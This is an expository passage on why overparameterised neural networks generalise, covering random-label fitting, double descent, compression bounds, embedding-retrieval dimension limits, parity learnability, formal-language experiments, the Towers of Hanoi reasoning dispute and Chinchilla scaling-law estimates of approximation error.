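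These runs used no *regularisers*, techniques that discourage overfitting, such as penalising large weights or training on randomly cropped images. Adding weight penalties and random cropping raised Inception's test accuracy on the true labels only from 85.8% to 89.1%, so regularisers account for little of its success.

### Why this undermined the advice to keep the class small

The classical argument for a small class is that the empirical risk is then close to the true risk for every member at once, so a predictor that fits the sample well is a good predictor. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) cite a standard textbook's corollary in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*: a model with zero training error will typically predict poorly on new data.

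A guarantee that depends only on the class and the number of examples has to hold for any labels. With random labels, Inception's training error was 0% and its test error about 90%. Any such guarantee for its class must therefore allow a gap of about 90 percentage points between training and test error, so it can't explain why the gap was only 14 points with true labels. Because these networks can match random labels, their Rademacher complexity is close to its maximum, and a bound based on it gives no information.

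Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* why the experiment rules out the possibility that training reaches only a small part of the class, to which the guarantee would apply. If the reachable part were small, the same training procedure would have failed to fit the random labels.

They also argue more generally that when some labels are unpredictable, no theorem can prove that the gap between true and empirical risk shrinks to zero for a predictor that fits every training label. If the Bayes risk is 20% because a fifth of labels are unpredictable, such a predictor has an empirical risk of zero but a true risk of at least 20%, however large the sample.

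### What a perfect fit reveals about approximation error

If the 50,000 training images were the whole distribution, the Bayes risk would be zero and so would the approximation error of these classes, for the true labels and for essentially any others. Zhang and colleagues show that a network with one ReLU unit per example can fit any labels with only 2n + d weights, for n examples with d inputs. For their CIFAR-10 images, that is about 102,000 weights, less than a tenth as many as the networks in the table had.

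The approximation error on the true distribution also depends on images outside the sample. All four networks fit the training images, yet the fully connected ones misclassify about half of the new images. The experiment does not show whether this is because their classes contain no better predictor or because training produced a poor one.

The test results do give an upper limit on approximation error, because the best predictor in a class is at least as good as any predictor that training finds. The best Inception network, trained with random crops, was wrong on 10.7% of the 10,000 test images, so the approximation error of its class is at most 10.7%, give or take the sampling error of the test. For the network with one hidden layer, the same reasoning gives a limit of about 50%, which is nearly useless.

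The random-label experiment shows the gap between a predictor's empirical risk and its true risk. It gives no information about approximation error, because every predictor, including the Bayes predictor, is wrong on 90% of new images. Even a class containing a single constant function therefore has no approximation error, and the network that memorised the labels has no excess risk.

### Double descent

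In the classical account, test error falls as the hypothesis class grows, reaches a minimum and then rises. Belkin and colleagues found that the error often falls again if the class keeps growing, a pattern they named *double descent*.

Their clearest experiment used 10,000 images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The network had one hidden layer with fixed random weights, and only its N output weights were fitted, by least squares. When N exceeds the number of images, infinitely many sets of output weights fit the data exactly, and the procedure returns the one with the smallest sum of squares. As N increased, test error fell, then rose to a peak at N = 10,000, the *interpolation threshold*, where the network first fits every example exactly. At the peak, the classifier had no predictive ability. As N increased further, the error fell below its earlier minimum.

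When Belkin and colleagues trained all the weights of a network on 4,000 digits, the threshold was at about 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units. The network has ten outputs for each digit, so it has to match 40,000 numbers.

Linear regression shows where the peak comes from. Suppose we fit a linear predictor with p independent, normally distributed inputs to n examples whose outputs are pure noise with variance 1. The Bayes predictor always returns zero, and it belongs to the class for every p, so the approximation error is always zero. If we again choose the smallest weights when several settings fit, the expected excess risk is

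$$\frac{p}{n-p-1}\ \text{ for } p<n-1,\qquad \frac{n}{p-n-1}\ \text{ for } p>n+1$$

With 1,000 examples, this gives:

| Inputs | 100 | 500 | 900 | 990 | 1,010 | 1,100 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess risk | 0.11 | 1.0 | 9.1 | 110 | 111 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.11 |

Near the threshold, essentially only one setting of the weights fits the noise, and those weights are huge. With far more inputs than examples, many settings fit, and the one with the smallest norm spreads the noise over many tiny weights. Belkin and colleagues saw the same effect when they fitted ten points with one-dimensional inputs using random ReLU units. The norm of the weights, on a common scale, fell from about 695 with 40 units to about 159 with 4,000, and the fitted curve became smoother.

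All the error in the table is estimation error, but approximation error can also contribute to a peak. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, note that linear models can have a peak even without label noise if the class is misspecified. The part of the target that the class cannot represent then acts like noise, as the curvature of x² did when it scattered the fitted lines.

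Nakkiran and colleagues looked for double descent in modern networks. They varied the width of ResNet18, a convolutional network with 18 layers, and trained each version for 4,000 passes through the data. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, test error peaked even with the original labels, at about the width where the network could only just fit the training set. On CIFAR-10, test error levelled off near that width with the original labels and peaked when they made some of the labels wrong.

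Nakkiran et al. (2019) define the *effective model complexity* of a training procedure as the largest number of examples that it can fit with almost no error. This number depends on training time as well as network size. They conjecture that when it is close to the number of training examples, increasing it can raise the test error. The test error of a large network trained on partly wrong labels can therefore fall, rise, and fall again as training continues. Adding data can also raise the test error of a network of a given size, because fitting more examples takes a larger network. Some sizes of transformer had a higher test loss on translation when trained on 18,000 sentences than when trained on 4,000.

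It is less clear how often the peak matters in practice. OpenAI's *Deep double descent* reports that the peak appears when training uses no early stopping or regularisation. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests that this condition may explain why studies of how language models improve with size generally do not show the peak. Even for CIFAR-100, *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) found a peak in the test loss but not in the share of wrong answers.

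### Counting effective parameters

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, reply that the second descent appears because the horizontal axis combines two ways of making the model larger. Belkin and colleagues had also reported double descent for decision trees. They let a single tree grow until it could grow no further, then averaged more and more such trees, and plotted the error against the total number of leaves. When Curth and colleagues varied the number of leaves per tree and the number of trees separately, adding leaves gave a U-shaped or L-shaped error curve, and adding trees only lowered the error. The peak occurs where the experiment switches from adding leaves to adding trees, and switching earlier moves or removes it.

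Regression with random features implicitly changes method in a similar way once there are more features than examples. The smallest-weights solution is then equivalent to building n combinations of the features without using the labels and running ordinary least squares on them. Extra features improve the combinations, but the number of fitted coefficients stays at n.

To compare such methods on one scale, Curth and colleagues write each prediction as a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights $s_i(x)$, and define the *effective number of parameters* as

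$$p_{\text{eff}} = n \times \text{average over new inputs } x \text{ of } \sum_{i=1}^n s_i(x)^2$$

For a predictor that averages the labels of the k nearest of n training examples, the effective number of parameters is n/k. In experiments on trees, boosting and random features, the effective number stops rising at the interpolation threshold and then falls. The test error follows the classical U-shape when plotted against this number.

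In the pure-noise example, the effective number is 1,000 times the excess risk, so 10,000 inputs and 100 inputs both count as about 111 parameters. The effective number tracks the excess risk partly by definition. Noise of variance σ² adds σ² times the sum of the squared weights to the error of a prediction, so the effective number measures the part of the error that comes from noise. Because it describes a fitted predictor, it is also little help in choosing a class before training.

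Curth and colleagues did not study deep networks, but *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar, 2024) extended the measure to neural networks by treating training as a series of small linear updates. The experiments trained networks with one hidden layer to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. Past the interpolation threshold, the effective number of parameters on unseen images fell as the networks grew.

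### Hard limits and soft preferences

One conclusion from these experiments is that the hypothesis class no longer explains what an overparameterised network learns. The class contains a perfect fit for every labelling of the training data, so it cannot determine which perfect fit training returns. Zhang and colleagues argue that nobody has found a precise formal measure under which these enormous models are simple. Belkin and colleagues think the important question is whether the algorithm's way of choosing among perfect fits suits the problem.

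A preference for small weights explains only part of the results. When stochastic gradient descent starts a linear model at zero and reaches a perfect fit, it finds the perfect fit with the smallest norm. Zhang and colleagues fitted the MNIST training data perfectly with a minimum-norm solution, which had a test error of 1.2%. Preprocessing the images with a wavelet transform then halved the error, although the norm rose from about 220 to 390.

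Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, draws the opposite conclusion, that the older theory survives if a *soft preference* among the members replaces a hard limit on the class. The example is a polynomial of high degree whose training loss includes a penalty:

$$\text{misfit} + \sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2, \qquad \gamma>1$$

Here $w_j$ is the coefficient of $x^j$, so the penalty is larger for higher powers. The fit is close to a line when the data lie on a line, but a polynomial of degree 150 can still fit pure noise. In Wilson's tests on three targets and a range of sample sizes, a penalised polynomial of degree 15 matched or outperformed both a quadratic and an unpenalised polynomial of degree 15.

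A long-established theorem covers this case. Before seeing the data, give each predictor h in a countable class a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h satisfies

$$R(h)\le \hat R(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac1{P(h)}+\ln\frac1\delta}{2n}}$$

For a single h, the chance that its risk exceeds this bound is at most δP(h). These chances add up to at most δ over the whole class. The bound includes the weight P(h) of the predictor that training returned, but not the size of the class.

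One way to choose the weights is to fix a file format in advance and set P(h) = 2^(−C), where C is the number of bits in the compressed file for h. Suppose a network fits all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels and compresses to 5,000 bits. With δ = 0.05, the bound on its error is about 19%. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels needs about 166,000 bits, because each label takes log₂ 10 bits to store. Its bound is 107%, which guarantees nothing. The bound therefore separates the two cases, which Rademacher complexity could not do. Wilson cites a 2022 result by Lotfi and colleagues that uses a refined bound of this type to prove, with 95% probability, an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters.

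Wilson also points out that this puzzling behaviour is not unique to neural networks. A Gaussian process, a much older method that averages over infinitely many functions, fits CIFAR-10 exactly even when some of the labels are wrong, and its test accuracy declines gradually as the share of wrong labels rises. The behaviour also doesn't seem to depend on stochastic gradient descent. Wilson cites experiments in which people drew random weights until some happened to fit the data, and these networks predicted about as well as trained ones. Wilson says it is an open question why larger networks are biased toward more compressible functions.

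Sterkenburg and colleagues object that calling this preference "simplicity" hides an assumption. The classical theorem depends on the size of a class, so it applies equally to a small class of complicated functions. The length of a file depends on the format, and the same function can be short in one format and long in another. Bounds like Lotfi's are tight only if the predictors that fit the data also happen to be compressible, which depends on the data.

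This objection is right that the theorem cannot show that simple functions are more likely to predict well, because the bound holds for any weights chosen in advance, including weights that favour bizarre functions. But a hard limit needs a similar assumption, that the class contains a good predictor. If that assumption is wrong, a hard limit can leave an approximation error, whereas a soft preference that gives a good predictor a low weight only raises the number of examples the learner needs. In the bound above, a file ten times as long needs about ten times as many examples for the same guarantee.

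So the class view survives in a modified form, in which the preference, rather than the boundary of the class, limits what the network learns. The preference can still suit some tasks badly. Teney and colleagues, cited by Sterkenburg and colleagues, found that the bias of ReLU networks towards simple functions is close to optimal for classifying images but inadequate for some other tasks, such as learning from tables of data.

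## Experiments on tasks whose solution is known

When a fully connected network mislabels half of the CIFAR-10 test images, nobody knows how much of that error is unavoidable for any predictor in its hypothesis class. This is easier to determine on a task with a known solution, because the experimenter knows the Bayes risk, or at least a risk that some predictor reaches.

When a network has a high error even on its training data, either no setting of its weights does better or training missed the settings that do. Experimenters try to separate these cases by writing good weights by hand, training the network to copy a more accurate one, fitting it directly to the test answers, or enlarging the class and checking whether the error falls. Finding an accurate member of the class by any method puts an upper limit on the approximation error. If every attempt fails, the class may still contain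 an accurate member, and only a proof can exclude that.

### Copying a more accurate network

In *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, Ba and Caruana (2013) trained networks to copy other networks and also enlarged the hypothesis class. Their main task was TIMIT, a set of recordings in which a classifier has to identify phonemes, the basic sounds of speech. They trained shallow and deep networks on the labels, then averaged the outputs of nine deep convolutional networks to get a more accurate predictor. Finally, they discarded the labels of the 1.1 million training examples and trained new shallow networks to reproduce the nine networks' average score for each possible label.

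| Network | Parameters | Trained on | Phoneme error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, 8,000 units | 12 million | Labels | 23.1% |
| One hidden layer, 50,000 units | 100 million | Labels | 23.0% |
| One hidden layer, 400,000 units | 180 million | Labels | 23.6% |
| Three hidden layers | 12 million | Labels | 21.9% |
| One convolutional network | 13 million | Labels | 19.5% |
| Average of nine convolutional networks | 125 million | Labels | 18.5% |
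| One hidden layer, 8,000 units | 12 million | The nine networks' scores | 21.6% |
| One hidden layer, 400,000 units | 180 million | The nine networks' scores | 20.0% |

The shallow networks trained on labels stayed at an error of about 23% even with fifteen times as many parameters, but the copies show that networks with one hidden layer can do better. The copies have an extra 250 linear units between the input and the hidden layer to speed up training. These add no functions to the class, because the weights on either side of them multiply out into a single matrix. The class with 400,000 hidden units therefore contains a predictor with an error of about 20.0%, so about 3.6 points of the error of the network of that size trained on labels were not approximation error. The test set has only 24 speakers, so the exact figures are uncertain.

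The scores may be easier to learn from than the labels because they rank all 183 answers for each example, while a label gives only one. The copies still did worse than the nine networks they copied. Ba and Caruana attribute this to a shortage of fresh recordings, which forced them to reuse the training examples, where the nine networks were most likely to have overfitted.

The result carried over only partly to images. Fully connected networks did badly on CIFAR-10 at any depth, so Ba and Caruana gave their shallow copy one convolutional layer, and it matched networks with several. *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?* (2016), a follow-up by Gregor Urban, Caruana and others, used more accurate teachers and limited the copies to roughly as many parameters as the teacher. The copies could be shallower than the teacher, but they needed several convolutional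 layers to come close to its accuracy. This is evidence that shallow classes of that size contain no good approximation of the teacher, but it is not proof, because training may have failed to find one.

### Fitting search vectors to the test answers

Many search systems use an *encoder* network to turn each document into a vector of d numbers in advance, and later to turn each query into another vector of d numbers. Such a system scores each document by the inner product of the two vectors and returns the k documents with the highest scores. A table of these scores, with a row for each query and a column for each document, has rank at most d.

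In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) derive a lower bound on the embedding dimension a search task requires. They build a table with one row per query, marking each relevant document +1 and each irrelevant one −1. The table's *sign rank* is the lowest rank of any real-valued table with the same signs. If d-dimensional vectors score every relevant document above every irrelevant one for each query, their dot products form a table of rank at most d. Subtracting a suitable threshold from each row gives the right signs and raises the rank by at most 1, so d must be at least the sign rank minus 1. Sign rank can be arbitrarily high, so for any d there is a search task that d-dimensional vectors cannot solve, however they are trained.

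To estimate the collection size at which real systems might reach this limit, Weller and colleagues removed the encoder and optimized the vectors directly. They made a query for every pair among n documents and ran gradient descent on the test queries themselves, adding documents until the vectors no longer answered every query correctly. The largest solvable collection grew roughly as the cube of the vector dimension d. Extrapolating this curve gave limits of about 500,000 documents for 512 dimensions, 4 million for 1,024 and 250 million for 4,096.

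They also turned the task into ordinary language in a dataset called LIMIT. Its 50,000 documents are short profiles that list things a person likes, and its 1,000 queries have the form "who likes quokkas?". Each query has two relevant profiles, and the queries cover nearly all the pairs among 46 of the profiles. The top 100 results from the best encoders included fewer than 20% of the relevant profiles. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro read the 46 profiles and all the queries together and answered every query correctly.

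### How many dimensions the task needs

Several replies in 2026 show that a short list of answers needs very few dimensions, however many documents there are. For pairs, four are enough. Give each document a different whole number t and the vector (t, t², t³, t⁴). The query vector (420, −142, 20, −1) then gives document t the score

$$441-(t-3)^2(t-7)^2$$

Documents 3 and 7 score 441, documents 4 and 6 score 432, and every other document scores less. For lists of k documents, the same construction uses a polynomial of degree 2k, so it takes 2k dimensions. Wang, Yin and colleagues use this construction in *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval* (2026) to argue that search systems fail because of what they learn, not because of geometry. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) credits the underlying shape, the cyclic polytope, to David Gale.

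Once there are more than 2k documents, fewer than 2k dimensions are not enough. By Radon's theorem, any 2k + 1 points in 2k − 1 dimensions split into two groups whose convex hulls overlap. No query can then score one whole group above the other, and the smaller group has at most k documents. According to *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (2026), mathematicians published the exact answer in work on polytopes before it reappeared as a result about search.

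Archish S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* that LIMIT therefore needs at most five dimensions. The fifth allows one threshold for all queries. Weller and colleagues' freely fitted vectors needed 12 dimensions for the 46 profiles, so even fitting the test answers directly had left an optimisation error.

Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, traced much of that error to the loss function. They repeated the experiment of Weller and colleagues, replacing InfoNCE, which makes all the documents compete for each query, with a loss that treats each query-document pair separately. Training with the new loss succeeded at close to five dimensions almost regardless of the number of documents, while InfoNCE again needed far more. The cubic curve therefore describes the results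 of one training method, and extending it to 4,096 dimensions is weak evidence of what such vectors can represent.

The four-dimensional construction is still no use in practice, because the scores are too close together. Bangachev and colleagues measure this closeness by the *margin*. Vectors of length 1 have margin m if every relevant document scores at least m and every irrelevant one at most −m. For pairs among 50,000 documents in five dimensions, they guarantee a margin of only about 7 × 10^(−21), whereas ordinary 32-bit numbers keep about seven digits. The best possible margin for lists of k documents, in any number of dimensions, is about 1/(2√k) when k is large. Wang and colleagues find the same limit in the conference version of their paper. Bangachev and colleagues prove that reaching a fixed fraction of this limit takes on the order of k log(n/k) dimensions, where n is the total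 number of documents. For ten documents out of a million, that is about 115 before the constant factor, and common encoders have 768 dimensions or more.

The geometric limit does matter when the list of answers is long, because the minimum number of dimensions grows with the list's length, k. A system that has to return any possible set of 1,000 documents from a large collection needs at least 2,000 dimensions. Structure in the queries can raise the minimum further. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) constructs tasks for which single vectors need exponentially many dimensions, whatever loss function is used to train them. *Multi-vector* models, which keep a vector for each token of a text and match tokens individually, need only polynomially many on these tasks.

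### Good vectors that trained encoders do not find

Even if the geometry allows accurate search, an encoder still has to compute the right vector for a query it has never seen. Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard Even When Vector Retrieval Is Geometrically Easy*, measured these two things separately on 20 datasets. They kept the document vectors from existing encoders and used each test query's correct answers to search for the best possible query vector. On nearly all the datasets, the query vectors found this way retrieved at least 95% of the relevant documents, even with a small encoder of 768 dimensions. The exception was a dataset on COVID research, where half the queries have 529 or more relevant documents. The encoders' own query vectors rarely retrieved more than 50% of the relevant documents and often retrieved less than 25%.

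The encoders had learned their training queries well. On BRIGHT, a benchmark of hard questions, the larger of the two, Qwen3-Embedding-4B, retrieved 98% of the relevant documents for its training queries and 25% for new ones. So the class contained encoders that fit the training queries, and training found one. Most of the error on new queries came from how the learner chose among those encoders.

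On LIMIT, the same encoder retrieved every relevant profile for the training queries but only 6.8% for new ones, although each relevant profile had appeared in training. A multi-vector model, GTE-ModernColBERT, reached 99.8% on new queries with the same training data. Single vectors can also represent a good solution, which is easy to write by hand. Each of LIMIT's 1,850 attributes gets its own coordinate, each profile is a list of zeros and ones marking its attributes, and each query has a 1 only in the coordinate of the attribute it asks about. This works for every possible profile and fits within Qwen3's 2,560 dimensions. The multi-vector model probably does better because token-to-token matching suits the task, so a few hundred training queries are enough.

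Researchers disagree about how much extra training helps. Weller and colleagues trained an encoder on similar examples, and the share of relevant profiles in its top ten rose from near zero to at most 2.8%. They concluded that unfamiliar text was not the cause. Archish S and colleagues went from about 1% to about 40%. The training data may explain the difference, since Weller and colleagues used attributes that never appear in the test, whereas Archish S and colleagues split the LIMIT data at random. However, their retrained encoder's retrieval performance fell by over 40% on MS MARCO, a standard collection of web searches, while a multi-vector model's fell by about 1%.

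### Parity, a function that is easy to write and hard to learn

Wikum and colleagues list three possible reasons why no trained encoder finds the good vectors. A small encoder may be unable to compute them, nobody may have found the right training method, or learning them may be computationally hard. They use a construction based on parity to show that the third can happen.

Suppose the input has P bits, and the label is 1 if an even number of certain relevant bits are 1, and −1 otherwise. If t is the number of relevant bits that are 1, then

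$$(-1)^t = 1-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t)+4\sum_{i=1}^{P-1}(-1)^{i+1}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t-i)$$

The right-hand side is a zigzag that alternates between 1 and −1 at the whole numbers. Since t is a weighted sum of the inputs, with weight 1 on the relevant bits and 0 on the others, one hidden layer of P units computes the label exactly, so the approximation error is zero whichever bits are relevant.

The difficulty is finding the relevant bits. Gradient descent learns from averages over many examples. In 1993 Michael Kearns introduced a model of this kind of learning. The learner chooses a function of an example, with values between −1 and 1, and receives its average over the distribution to within a tolerance τ. According to Wikum and colleagues, this model covers stochastic gradient descent with small batches, under certain conditions on batch size and precision.

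Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated when the inputs are uniformly random. For any one question, therefore, at most 1/τ² parities can move the answer by more than τ from what it would be with coin-flip labels. For all the others, the learner may receive the same reply, so it can't tell them apart. With 100 bits there are about 10^30 parities. If τ is 0.001, each question distinguishes at most a million of them, so a learner that has to succeed on every parity needs on the order of 10^24 questions.

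Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah showed in 2017 that the gradient for a random parity is almost the same whichever bits are relevant. In their experiments, networks did no better than guessing once the inputs had about 30 bits. A network with enough units can still fit any finite sample of parity labels, as it can fit random labels, but it then fails on new inputs.

The examples contain all the information the learner needs. Each one gives a linear equation, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, for the unknown set of relevant bits. Wikum and colleagues show that, for P bits, 2P examples almost always determine the set, and solving the equations takes about P³ steps. For 100 bits, that is 200 examples and a million steps. So the limit applies to learners that see only averages. The exact method is also sensitive to noise, since a single wrong label can make its solution wrong.

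In the search task of Wikum and colleagues, each document has a short code of bits. Each bit of the code that a query should retrieve is the parity of a hidden set of the query's keywords, so changing one keyword can change the correct answer completely. A small network with one hidden layer computes the right query vector, but a learner given only averages needs exponentially many of them to beat random guessing. Wikum and colleagues acknowledge that the task is contrived and may not resemble real searches.

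Parity becomes learnable when only a few bits matter. There are 19,600 ways to choose 3 relevant bits from 50, but about 10^14 ways to choose 25. In 2022 Boaz Barak and colleagues trained several kinds of network on the parity of k bits hidden among n. The networks learned it, and the number of steps they needed grows as a power of n, with an exponent proportional to k. The error stayed near chance for a long time and then dropped suddenly, but their analysis shows that the weights had been moving gradually towards the relevant bits all along. An experimenter who stopped training early might have wrongly attributed the error to the limits of the hypothesis class.

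Including intermediate steps in the training data removes most of the search. If each bit is written as 1 or −1, the parity is a product, and the data can include the running product after each relevant bit. Multiplying two neighbouring running products gives the bit that came between them. That bit correlates perfectly with one input and not at all with the others, so the learner has only n candidates to check at each step instead of every set of k bits. In 2024 Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki proved a result of this kind for a one-layer transformer. It learns parity in a single gradient update if the loss includes the intermediate parities and the model is given the correct earlier steps during training. Without intermediate supervision, gradient methods of finite precision need a very large number of steps. This benefit to training is separate from the extra expressive power that chain of thought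 gives a transformer.

### Smooth functions

Few people need to learn parity, so it may be an unfair test. In 2020, Ben Adcock and Nick Dexter tested networks of different widths and depths on functions from numerical analysis, including smooth functions, which theorems guarantee small networks can approximate well. The trained networks did poorly on the smooth functions compared with the best standard methods, but did well on some others, such as functions with jumps.

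They also proved that the gap can close, because some network architecture and training procedure performs as well as the best standard method on smooth functions. The network works essentially the same way as that method, with hidden layers that compute polynomials and training that determines how to combine them. The theorem therefore guarantees no better accuracy than the older method, but it shows that the gap isn't due to a general inability of networks to represent or learn these functions.

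### Formal languages

A *formal language* is a set of strings, such as all strings with an even number of 1s (parity), or all strings of correctly nested brackets. Theorists rank languages by the machine needed to recognise them. A machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise the *regular* languages, which include parity. Nested brackets of several kinds need a stack, a memory from which the machine removes the most recently added item first. Researchers can generate unlimited examples from formal languages with known answers, and test a network on strings longer than any it saw in training.

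In a 2023 paper, Grégoire Delétang and colleagues trained 20,910 models across 15 tasks, using strings of up to 40 symbols, and tested them on strings of up to 500. Simple recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and update a vector of numbers, generalised only on regular tasks. LSTMs, recurrent networks whose design lets them keep counters, also handled tasks that need counting. Only networks with an added stack or tape solved tasks that need more memory. Transformers failed even on several regular tasks, including parity, where they scored close to chance on long strings.

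For recurrent networks, this order agrees with the theory that a network with a fixed number of finite-precision values has finitely many states. But the theory doesn't explain the failures at these lengths, because counting to 500 takes 9 bits and a network with a few hundred numbers in its state can store thousands. The proven limit would matter only on far longer strings, so the networks must have failed because of how they learned to use their memory.

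Approximation error does not explain the transformers' failure on parity, because the class contains a solution, the two-layer construction of Chiang and Cholak, which computes parity at every length. Many transformers that are right on every string of up to 40 symbols are wrong on longer ones, and nothing in training favors one that is right at every length.

Theorems about formal languages concern *recognition*, deciding whether a string belongs to a language, but experiments often test something else, such as predicting the next symbol. In a 2025 paper, Alexandra Butoi and colleagues instead trained networks directly as recognisers of languages from several levels of the hierarchy. Simple recurrent networks and LSTMs often did better than transformers. Extra training objectives, such as predicting the next symbol, sometimes helped, but none helped for every language and type of network.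 If results depend this much on the training objective, a low score on one language is weak evidence about what that class of network can express.

### The dispute over puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Apple, June 2025) tested language models on puzzles whose size could be varied, and reported that accuracy collapsed beyond a certain size. In one puzzle, the Towers of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of discs between three pegs. In another, River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another's agent unless the actor's own agent is present. The models had to list every move. They used fewer tokens on the largest puzzles, and supplying the solution algorithm did not help. The paper attributed these results to a basic weakness in carrying out logical steps.

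The replies objected to the test. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, so some of the failures were on impossible puzzles. The Towers of Hanoi needs 2^N − 1 moves for N discs, which is 32,767 for 15 discs. At ten tokens a move, the list would take over 300,000 tokens, more than the models could write. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that several of the models did very well when asked for a program that prints the moves for 15 discs, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. These tests were preliminary, and they measure whether a model can write the well-known recursive program, not whether it can carry out thousands of steps without a mistake.

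Neither objection accounts for all the failures. The Apple researchers replied that most models already failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which has an 11-move solution. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) retested models on both puzzles and found that they still failed at the Towers of Hanoi with around eight discs, which takes 255 moves and fits easily in an answer. But when it used only solvable versions of River Crossing, the models solved cases with over 100 pairs.

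This is less contradictory than it looks, because the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. More than five pairs can cross only if the boat holds at least four people, and then an easy routine works: two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until everyone is across. The routine takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs, and nobody is ever without their own agent. With three pairs and a boat for two, the solver has to find a sequence in which some pairs split up and come back together, so 11 moves can be harder than 197.

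The scoring may also exaggerate the collapse, because a longer task has more chances for error. If one wrong move makes the whole list count as wrong, a model that errs once in a thousand moves solves 10 discs about 36% of the time and 15 discs almost never.

The form of the answer can matter just as much on ordinary benchmarks. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) gave the same three models school mathematics problems with and without room to write out their steps. They solved 14% to 40% when they had to answer at once and 74% to 94% when they could write first. On programming problems, writing out the reasoning lowered the smaller Qwen model's score from 74% to 46% and raised the larger one's from 62% to 85%, so which model scored higher depended on the format of the test.

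## Measurements on large language models

Unlike for parity or the Towers of Hanoi, nobody knows what a perfect predictor would score on ordinary text. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next, averaged over a text. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2 corresponds to choosing among about 7.4 (e²) equally likely tokens. The Bayes risk, or *entropy of text*, is the loss of the best possible predictor. Researchers try to estimate both this entropy and the approximation error by training many models and fitting a formula to their losses.

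### A formula with three terms

The best-known formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. The team, at DeepMind, trained over 400 transformers with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. They wanted to find the best model size for a fixed computing budget, but they derived the formula from a decomposition of risk. E stands for the Bayes risk. The size term, A/N^α, stands for the gap between the Bayes predictor and the best transformer of size N, which is the approximation error. The data term, B/D^β, covers everything else. It combines estimation error with optimisation error, because the model sees a finite sample, usually only once, and then training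 stops.

Other researchers interpret the terms similarly. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) attributes "misspecification error" to having too few parameters, and *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) calls the model-size term approximation error and the data term optimisation error.

DeepMind used the results to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The size of each term for Chinchilla depends on the fitted constants, which Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) revised in *Chinchilla Scaling* by reconstructing 245 of the runs from the colours of the points in a published figure and refitting the formula. The DeepMind team confirmed that the original fit was off because their optimiser had stopped too early. The printed constants were also rounded, and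 rounding an exponent matters when it applies to a number as large as a trillion. The main refit leaves out five runs with very few tokens per parameter because their losses were unusually high, and a second one includes them.

| Constants | E | Size term | Data term | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.69 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.92 |
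| Besiroglu and colleagues, 240 runs | 1.82 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 245 runs | 1.89 | 0.084 | 0.041 | 2.01 |

The size term is about 0.08 in every row, or 4% of the loss. The data term varies fourfold, so the size term makes up from a third to two thirds of the excess risk. The standard error of E in the main re-fit is 0.03, more than a third of the size term.

The advice on model size depends less on this split, because E doesn't affect which combination of N and D is best for a given budget. The unrounded DeepMind constants give an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, and the re-fit gives about 20, the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that the original guidance remains valid when the analysis changes.

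### Training error inside the size term

The size term, A/N^α, is supposed to describe a perfectly trained transformer, but none of the runs trained one. As D grows, the formula approaches E + A/N^α, which is the loss that one training recipe would reach with unlimited text. If the recipe fails to find the best weights however much text it uses, as gradient descent does on parity, the size term includes the resulting extra loss.

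*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) reports signs that the size term depends on the training set-up, in small transformers trained on web text. The exponent α averaged about 0.35 with the standard set-up and was about 0.5 with *maximal update parameterisation*, which changes how the starting weights and learning rates scale with width. At 0.5, ten times as many parameters would divide the size term by 3.2, compared with 2.2 at 0.35. The training set-up does not change which functions a network can represent, so a pure approximation error would not depend on it. The evidence is preliminary, because the two sets of runs also differed in batch size and in the length of text the models could read.

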